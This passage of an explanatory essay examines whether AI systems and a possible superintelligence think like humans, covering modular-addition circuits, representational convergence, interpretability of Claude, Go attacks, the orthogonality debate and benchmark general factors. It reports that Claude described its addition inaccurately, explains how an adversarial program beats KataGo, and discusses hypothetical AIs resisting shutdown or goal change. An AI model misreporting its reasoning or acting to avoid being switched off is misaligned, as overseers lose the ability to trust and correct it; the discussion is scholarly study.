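The new point is at 30 degrees, which is where 1 belongs. The network then scores each possible answer by how close it is to this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.866.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives $(0.25, 0.067)$. This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is on one side of the centre, for example, and that of 5 and 8 is on the other. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, like identifying a slice of pizza together with the slice opposite. Zhong and colleagues show that it can do this with absolute values, which come out the same on both sides of the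 centre:

$$\alpha = |0.25| - |0.067| = 0.183$$

$$\beta = \frac{|0.25 + 0.067| - |0.25 - 0.067|}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.095$$

The point $(\alpha, \beta)$ is at about 27 degrees, closest to the position of 1 at 30 degrees. The answer 1 scores 0.206, compared with 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2.

Both algorithms give the right answer, but the Pizza algorithm scores it above the other answers by a much smaller margin. Its scores shrink when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For 2 and 8, which are exactly opposite, every answer scores zero. The real networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only three circles, its accuracy fell to 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles still had 100% accuracy. With one circle, the Pizza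 network's accuracy fell to 32.8%.

The network design largely determined which algorithm appeared. Standard transformers learned the Clock, since attention lets them multiply, while transformers with constant attention learned the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched between algorithms fairly sharply, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

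### Are they really different algorithms?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' collection. In both, the neurons after the attention step represented pairs of numbers as nearly the same flat disc of midpoints. The researchers found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

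McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure. They compare this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network provides a rougher clue of this kind, and the network combines the clues.

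I don't think this removes the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. Their Pizza network's confidence depends heavily on how far apart the two numbers are, and their Clock network's depends on it much less. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. At Marr's middle level, which covers algorithms and representations, two networks can follow the same outline with different steps.

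The remaining similarity must come mostly from the task. These networks were trained only on sums and their answers, with no human explanations of modular addition. The answers form a cycle, returning to zero after the largest value.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a sharper contrast. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from a page of 15 images. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One of these networks draws a skull.

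Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The two skulls look identical. Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could draw a picture of what each internal unit does.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. The network represents one idea, such as the shape of half a skull, several times in separate places (fractured), and parts that should be independent affect one another (entangled).

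The difference showed in the output when the researchers changed one weight at a time. Some changes to the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture. The two systems therefore behaved the same way but had very different prospects for learning to draw another face. A test of current performance would not detect this, though Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns might.

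Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of adding, or its separate methods may just have covered more cases.

The skull is weak evidence about large models. A network that draws a single picture doesn't need to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical, and Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if it had to draw trillions of them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that large datasets put networks under "extreme pressure" to break their world model into parts, because otherwise it wouldn't fit. Some of the bred skull's order may also come from the people who bred it, since people tend to like symmetry and could select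 for it.

Gradient descent can also produce orderly internal structure. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that learns regularities in the first one's internal activity and rewards the first for making that activity more regular. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had much tidier internal patterns. The same method helped a transformer learn division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Shaping a system's internal organisation during training can therefore affect how quickly it learns, even when the final scores are equal.

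### Arithmetic and rhyme in a language model

Language models are much harder to examine, but researchers can trace some of their calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model used two pathways at once. One estimated that the answer was around 92. The other calculated that the answer ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

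When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding column by column and carrying, which didn't match the calculation they had found inside it. The explanation resembled a human's because the training text contains many human explanations of addition, while the calculation developed separately as the model learned to get sums right.

Kumar and colleagues cite this addition as a sign of fractured representation. That seems a little harsh, since combining an estimate with an exact last digit is a sensible way to add two-digit numbers, and some people check their sums this way. Either way, schoolbook addition would have produced the same answer.

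Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model resembled a human writer more closely. Given a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this no longer rhymed.

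As with the learned look-ahead in chess networks, the evidence is that changing the model's representation of the future changed what it did beforehand. Choosing the rhyme early helps any writer who works from left to right and has to end on a rhyme, so this evidence doesn't show that the model plans because people do. The people who wrote the verse in the training data faced the same constraint, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the task and the data here.

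### How hidden differences come to light

Two systems that do equally well on normal inputs can behave very differently on unusual ones. The best-known example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program specifically to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of their games with KataGo at superhuman settings.

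The attacking program plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo mainly by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo fails to detect the threat. Human experts can learn this method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

A human player can count the empty points next to such a ring of stones and see that it is about to be captured. KataGo apparently judges the safety of stones in some other way, which works well in almost every ordinary game. Humans may have equally strange blind spots, but nobody can play millions of games against one person to find them.

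Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of the usual network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same attack. These results suggest that the weakness has more to do with how Go programs learn than with one network design. The experiments are two years old, however, so they don't show how well the newest programs would resist such attacks.

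Differences can also persist when researchers train networks to the same standard. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received 10,000 further updates of the same kind. Their accuracies then averaged 98.6% and 98.5%, but their internal representations still reflected their histories. They also disagreed on 2.7% of examples. Since each network got only about 1.5% wrong, they must have made mostly different mistakes.

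Even a difference in the random weights at the start of training can change how a model works inside. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models up to 50 times with the same design and data. They then matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another model. In one eight-layer design, the similarity was almost perfect in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the middle of the network. The main stream of information running through all the layers was much more stable, and a change to the training procedure made the heads more alike.

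Some apparent differences between networks come from how researchers compare them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks with different random starts learn the same features but represent them in different directions, like two maps of the same town drawn with north at different edges. The features look unrelated until a researcher rotates one network's representation to fit the other's.

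### Do better networks become more alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the strongest claim of convergence. They proposed that as neural networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in design, training data, or whether they process images or text.

As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, Huh and colleagues tested whether different models represent the same items as similar. Suppose we give a thousand photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, we list the ten photographs that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to the dog photograph's caption. If seven of those captions belong to photographs on the first list,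 the overlap is 0.7. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed better with vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend comes from how similarity is measured. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they are no more alike. For example, comparing every layer of one 12-layer network with every layer of another gives 144 scores, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304. If only the highest score is reported, it will tend to be higher for the larger pair by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by shuffling the photographs and captions so that they no longer matched, then measuring how much similarity remained by chance.

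After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that relationships between items converge more than distances do.

This remaining agreement is real, but its cause is less clear. Huh and colleagues attribute it to the world that pictures and words both describe. But people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, so the agreement could also reflect human interests. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that a network's internal structure mainly reflects the structure of its data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are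 clean and informative. Even then, a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the training procedure and objective determine which tests of similarity independently trained models reliably pass. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the choice of test items also matters, and there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation and recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

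Shared representations make it more plausible that two networks use the same algorithm, but they don't prove it. Two networks could place the numbers from 0 to 11 on exactly the same circle, so that each number has the same neighbours in both, while one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses the Pizza algorithm.

There is also some convergence within individual models. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Here the task explains the convergence well, because a model that has to handle many languages can save space by learning what "small" means once and connecting that meaning to each language's words.

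### A workspace like the brain's

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific claim of similarity to humans. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and unconscious, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace. A person can talk about this information, reason with it and use it for many purposes. For example, planning a shopping trip would involve the workspace, while keeping one's balance usually wouldn't.

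Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern makes the model more likely to mention spiders in all sorts of texts, the lens labels that pattern "spider", even when the model is writing about something else. The patterns the lens picks out make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. Bownds reports that the J-space had all five workspace properties they tested for.

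Some of this similarity comes from the method. The lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's words, so it is bound to find information that the model can put into words. The model also uses these patterns for reasoning and flexible control, which is more informative because the choice of lens doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the theory inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, add that the report changed partly in response to their questions while it was in progress. Their involvement probably improved the tests, but researchers who begin with a theory of the brain are also more likely to describe what they find in its terms.

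Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the lens can be useful outside Anthropic. *J-Space* also stresses that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

If the workspace is real, it may come from human text. People write down mostly what they can consciously report, and a network that learns to predict their writing may need to keep track of the same kind of information. But the task could also produce a workspace without human influence, because a system with many specialised processes benefits from making some results available to all of them. Researchers could help separate these explanations by looking for a workspace in a system that learned a wide range of tasks without human text. They would need a different lens, since the present one works only on systems that produce words.

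## Is superintelligence simply more of human intelligence?

Erler and Müller remark that people usually explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence, with "super" meaning "more of the same". Müller and Cannon (2021) had already put it this way in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Someone who accepts this phrase could mean three different things by it.

The most modest claim is that a superintelligence gets better results than people at the things they use their minds for, such as proving theorems and winning arguments. A bolder claim is that people have a single underlying capacity called intelligence, and a superintelligence has more of it. The boldest is that a superintelligence works like a human mind inside, reasoning the way people do but faster, more accurately or about harder problems.

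A company could build a separate program for every field, each with its own methods, and a switchboard that sends each question to the right program. If every program beat the best people in its field, the whole system would score higher than any person without having more of any single capacity. A neural network might instead have one general capacity that improves everything it does, but still calculate in ways that no person has.

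### What Bostrom's book implies

Both papers illustrate the phrase with Bostrom's 2014 definition. That definition specifies only performance and leaves implementation open, so it is a strange illustration of the view that a superintelligence would think like us.

Elsewhere, Bostrom seems to have a single capacity in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote a passage in which he places AI far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He then imagines it matching a person, later all of humanity combined, and finally going far beyond that. This ranking only makes sense if a machine, a person and humanity can all be placed on roughly the same scale. Bostrom also contrasts general intelligence with narrow skills. He notes that calculators and chess programs already outperform us, but that the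 deeper problems arise only when machines have enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board".

His remarks about motives count against the idea of a humanlike mind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes an earlier paper in which he says that an intelligent social species might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things. When he discusses goals, he uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense, which *The domain of orthogonality* gives as something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". So the book contains support for a single scale of intelligence, but very little for the view that a superintelligence would reason like a person.

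### Why someone might expect a humanlike mind

Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence we know of. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who explains that his colleagues concentrate on human-level systems because these give them a concrete target. The human brain also shows that a small object using modest energy can be broadly competent. No real system can store an answer to everything, so any superintelligence will have to compress what it knows, and the brain's method is the only one we know to work so broadly.

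Human intelligence is a single example, so it can't show that there is no other way to be intelligent. Flight evolved independently in several lineages, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that separate lineages can evolve the same ability with very different structures.

The definitions also take their domains from human interests. A system that surpasses people at persuasion has to predict how people will react, so it needs a lot of information about human minds, but it doesn't need to have a similar mind. Two of Block's imaginary machines predicted a person's replies by calculating the behaviour of particles or neurons, and neither reasoned the way the person did.

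The best argument that superintelligence would be humanlike is that current language models learn from human text. People write down their explanations, plans and mistakes, and a network that predicts this writing may copy some of the thinking behind it.

However, text records only part of how people think, and a model can learn to reproduce the text without following the same steps. The version of Claude that Lindsey and colleagues examined described its addition as the schoolbook method, but it actually combined an estimate of the sum with a separately calculated last digit. The argument also applies only to systems that learn from people. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so any resemblance to human players must come from the game or its designers.

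### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. Some fit the phrase "more of the same" better than others.

A speed superintelligence can do what a person does, but faster. The clearest case would be a detailed simulation of someone's brain running a thousand times as fast as the original. It would reason exactly as that person does and do a year's thinking in under nine hours, which is "more of the same" in almost every sense. But a program with completely different methods could also finish a year's work in nine hours, so even a speed superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have a humanlike mind.

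A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on work that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

A collective of people may not reason like a person, even though each of its members does. Its division of labour is part of its internal architecture, and nothing in a single mind corresponds to hiring a thousand specialists or sending a question to another department. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can react as quickly as any individual, but the company as a whole can't do any new thinking in that time and has to rely on procedures it developed over months or years. When it has to act quickly, the company therefore works more like a table of stored responses than like a very clever person.

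More human thought also doesn't bring proportionally better results. In the discussion after *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimates that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Others think that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), says each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. The commenters didn't have the data to settle the question, but on either explanation, adding more minds of the same kind is a poor way to get much higher scores.

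A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily faster or better at the things they can do. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain cognitive ability and people who lack it. A dog would not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years. This form of superintelligence fits "more of the same" worst, because it differs from human intelligence in what it can think about, and giving people more time wouldn't remove that difference.

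Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a sped-up human might spend what felt like centuries designing a mind of higher quality. So even if the first superintelligence reasoned like a person, its successors might not.

### Ordinary intelligence with better equipment

Some people think the word "superintelligence" is misleading because it would really be ordinary intelligence with better equipment. They have a point, since the usual reasons for expecting superintelligence mostly concern equipment. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's comparison of neurons with electronic components that are ten million times faster. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power, none of which is a new way of reasoning: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect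 copying, and direct sharing of what the copies learn.

This view has to be right in one sense, because a person with enough paper and time could calculate anything a computer can by carrying out each step of its program by hand. But someone who worked through AlphaZero's calculations this way would play superb Go while knowing nothing about the game, like Searle answering messages in Chinese he doesn't understand. The skill would come from the program's method, which needn't resemble anything a human player does.

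Better equipment also changes which methods are worth using. Levesque's Book D, for example, saves steps by using a table of 10,000 sums, which is hard for a person to memorize but easy for a computer to store. A system with vastly more memory and speed than a brain may have good reasons to use methods that would be impractical for us, and calling it "the same intelligence with better equipment" would hide that difference in method.

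Another argument for this view is that an answer counts as intelligent only if someone could explain it to a person who had enough time. If "enough time" means as long as it takes, the condition excludes almost nothing, because a person can check even a proof with a billion steps one step at a time. If it means a human lifetime, the condition excludes results that would work, such as a sound bridge design that takes two hundred years to explain.

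### Lawrence's argument about bandwidth

Neil Lawrence argues that a physical limit shaped how humans reason, which is a reason to expect brains and computers to develop different abstractions. Genewein and colleagues explain that he divides a system's internal processing capacity by the rate at which it can take in and send out information, and calls the result its embodiment factor.

Here is a rough illustration. Estimates of the brain's processing speed vary enormously, but suppose it performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and communicates 100 bits per second. Suppose also that a computer performs $10^{10}$ operations per second and has a connection that carries $10^9$ bits per second. The two ratios are

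$$\frac{10^{15}}{10^2} = 10^{13} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10^{10}}{10^9} = 10$$

A person can do ten trillion operations for every bit they communicate, while a computer can do only ten. Two computers working together could send each other the data, while two people have to summarise it and guess what the other already knows.

If Lawrence is right, a mind with better equipment might not need to reason as people do. Better equipment might even make some human abilities harder to match. For example, we may understand other people well because we have spent our lives guessing at thoughts they can't transmit. If so, a machine that has never had to guess might understand people less well, and so fall short of a definition that requires better-than-human performance in nearly every domain.

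Lawrence's argument is weaker as a reason to expect machines without abstractions. Every real machine has limited memory, data and time, and these limits force it to compress what it knows, as limited bandwidth does. The argument does make it plausible that a machine's abstractions could be much finer than ours, or divide the world up differently.

Bandwidth also matters for collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their weights. Unlike two people who have read different books, the copies could share what they learned without putting it into words, so a collective of them needn't work like a large, fast committee.

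### Would a superintelligence question its goals as people do?

Müller and Cannon think that confusion about whether superintelligence is "more of the same" intelligence humans have undermines the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore want only paperclips, and turn the planet and its inhabitants into them.

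Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. They think that in the singularity claim we imagine an agent like us but more intelligent, with what they call general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

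Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, a superintelligence must surpass people at ethics along with everything else. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them, and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a waste of a life, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

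Müller and Cannon ask why, if both premises are about instrumental intelligence, existing game-playing programs aren't already dangerous. A superhuman Go program has no information about electricity, money or people. To become a threat, it would have to consider things beyond the board, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous Go program would have to be more like the general. They find it arbitrary to suppose that such a program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but couldn't ask whether Go is worth winning, or think that some things matter more.

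Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could think of both, but that considering a statement is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it is less likely than we are to believe it. If "matters more" means "does more to win games of Go", the statement that something matters more than winning is false, and an intelligent program will reject it. If the phrase refers to some fixed standard, such as the amount of suffering in the world, the program may agree with the statement and still not care.

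Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers whether it should want to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

Häggström describes an exception, in which an AI that wants to maximize paperclips changes its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts a new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. Switching then leads to more paperclips, so the first AI rewrites its own goal. Häggström points out that this reasoning still serves the original goal. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental.

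He admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. That assumption would fail if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover objective moral truths, and if discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that both conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. Even if they do, we might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel pleasure more efficiently.

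A similar dispute took place in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion Cannon started. One reader offered as a counterexample AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length that would still need far too much computation to build. The reader called it unambiguously superintelligent, and its goal never changes. Another replied that AIXI isn't a counterexample because it can't reason about its goals at all. Müller and Cannon likewise observe that AIXI can't revise the rewards it pursues.

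Both readers were right about AIXI, and their dispute depends on whether results alone make a system superintelligent. If they do, AIXI qualifies even though it never questions its goal. Under such a definition, a superintelligence has to answer ethical questions better than people do, but it doesn't have to act on its answers. It might, for example, notice contradictions in a moral theory or predict which objections philosophers will find convincing.

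Müller and Cannon argue that reflection would change a superintelligence's goals, since it sometimes changes ours. This supports their conclusion only if a superintelligence reasons about its goals in roughly the way people do. They therefore rely on the strongest version of "more of the same", which Bostrom's definition doesn't contain.

They could respond that behaving well is one of the domains in which a superintelligence must outperform us. The paperclip maker would then not qualify as superintelligent. But it would be just as good at engineering and deception, so relabelling it wouldn't make anyone safer. The argument for danger depends on a system being effective at a wide range of tasks, and the essay *General purpose intelligence* suggests "efficiency" as a better word than "intelligence" for stating the thesis. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a very capable instrumental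 system could do enormous damage.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis have a better case about what is likely than about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the possibility of a superintelligence with hostile goals and then write as if they had shown that one is probable. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that sensitivity to ethical considerations might be so entangled with general problem-solving that removing it would damage problem-solving too. If so, ordinary training might produce fairly ethical systems, even though unethical ones are possible.

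*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be cleanly separated, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs. This is a reasonable account of animals, but an intelligence can have values without sharing ours. A highly intelligent wasp would presumably learn and reason about whatever helps wasps. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that opponents of the thesis need to show that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. Facts about how human intelligence evolved don't show this for a machine with a different history.

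### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that she includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were trained on more text than any person could read but did poorly at simple tasks like counting. These examples are a few years old, so those weaknesses may have disappeared. She warns more broadly that AI may never go through a stage of resembling an ordinary person, so anyone waiting for that stage as a sign that superintelligence is near could miss its approach.

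Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this idea by distinguishing familiar from strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Both are matters of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be stranger than either, because it has a different architecture, shares no evolutionary history with us, and has goals that its makers impose.

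"More of the same" could mean that a superintelligence has a humanlike pattern of strengths and weaknesses, or that it works the way humans do, and neither implies the other. A system could have the humanlike pattern but work in an entirely different way. A system that used largely human methods could have a very strange pattern of abilities because its memory was much larger.

Image-recognition programs provide evidence that AI systems can perform like people while working differently inside. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the program confidently gives the wrong label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to critics' conclusion that the programs never learned the concepts at all. The program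 and the person usually agree on the label, but they rely partly on different information, so an alteration can change the program's label without changing the person's.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) warn against dismissing an AI system's competence merely because its mechanism isn't human. The altered photographs illustrate why this matters. People fall for optical illusions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A machine's strange mistakes show that it has blind spots, and we still have to find out how large they are.

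The warning doesn't make every mechanism equally good. A program that has stored the answers to a published exam also works in a nonhuman way, but we'd be right to doubt its competence because it would fail on new questions. Someone assessing a strange system should therefore test how far its abilities extend, which doesn't require the system to resemble a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that savant systems are much more likely than a general superintelligence. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. This doesn't clearly follow. A different architecture is a reason to expect different strengths, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stay better at anything. Pocket calculators work quite differently from people, and we can no longer beat them at any kind of long multiplication.

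Their objection to a single scale of intelligence is more convincing. Suppose that an average person scores 100 on both mathematics and social judgement, while a machine scores 180 and 40. If the two tests count equally, the machine's average is 110, which is above the human level. If social judgement counts twice as much, the average is

$$\frac{180 + 2 \times 40}{3} \approx 87$$

A machine can fall below the human level when the weights given to different tasks change, even if the machine itself stays the same. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is uniquely correct. They also ask why humans should set the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and different species find different things easy.

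The choice of weights largely stops mattering when we compare people with a system that beats them at everything. A machine that scores 180 and 120 on two tests, both above the human level, ranks above people however we weight the tests. So Bostrom's definition doesn't need a single scale, and neither does the modest claim that a superintelligence gets higher scores than people. But another machine might score 130 and 170, and which of the two was more intelligent would again depend on the weights. To say that one superintelligence has more intelligence than another, we'd need evidence that the different abilities depend on a common capacity.

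## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests.

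### How to extract a general factor

A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help us estimate the other. Suppose a group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. If we rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, is 1, the three tests have a total variance of 3.

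Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights.) The three tests are all related in the same way, so the best choice is to give each a weight of $1/\sqrt{3}$. The variance of the weighted sum is then

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 6 \times 0.7}{3} = 2.4$$

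The 1s are the variances of the separate tests, and each of the three pairs contributes its correlation twice. The first component therefore accounts for $2.4/3$, or 80%, of the total variance. We lose the other 20% when we describe each person with a single number.

With $k$ tests that all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Even if $r$ is 0, the first component of three tests accounts for a third of the variance, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. The share also depends on the method. Factor analysis is meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each, and it would attribute only 70% of the variance to the general factor in this example.

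*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that in people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. These figures depend on who takes the tests. If we tested children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and arithmetic would correlate strongly just because older children are better at both. AI models resemble this group of children because newer models tend to do better at almost everything.

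### The general factor in AI models

In the 2024 version of their study, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed apparent near-copies, which left 591. The correlations between scores on the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the average for humans.

Part of the difference may come from the tests. Nine of the 12 used questions from a single large exam, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Many also had hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses and so raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people.

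Several later analyses found a strong general factor in newer models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has a much larger sample of models than *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which used only 19 of its 39 models in its main analysis because the others lacked some scores.

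| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | factor analysis |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onward | about half | principal components |
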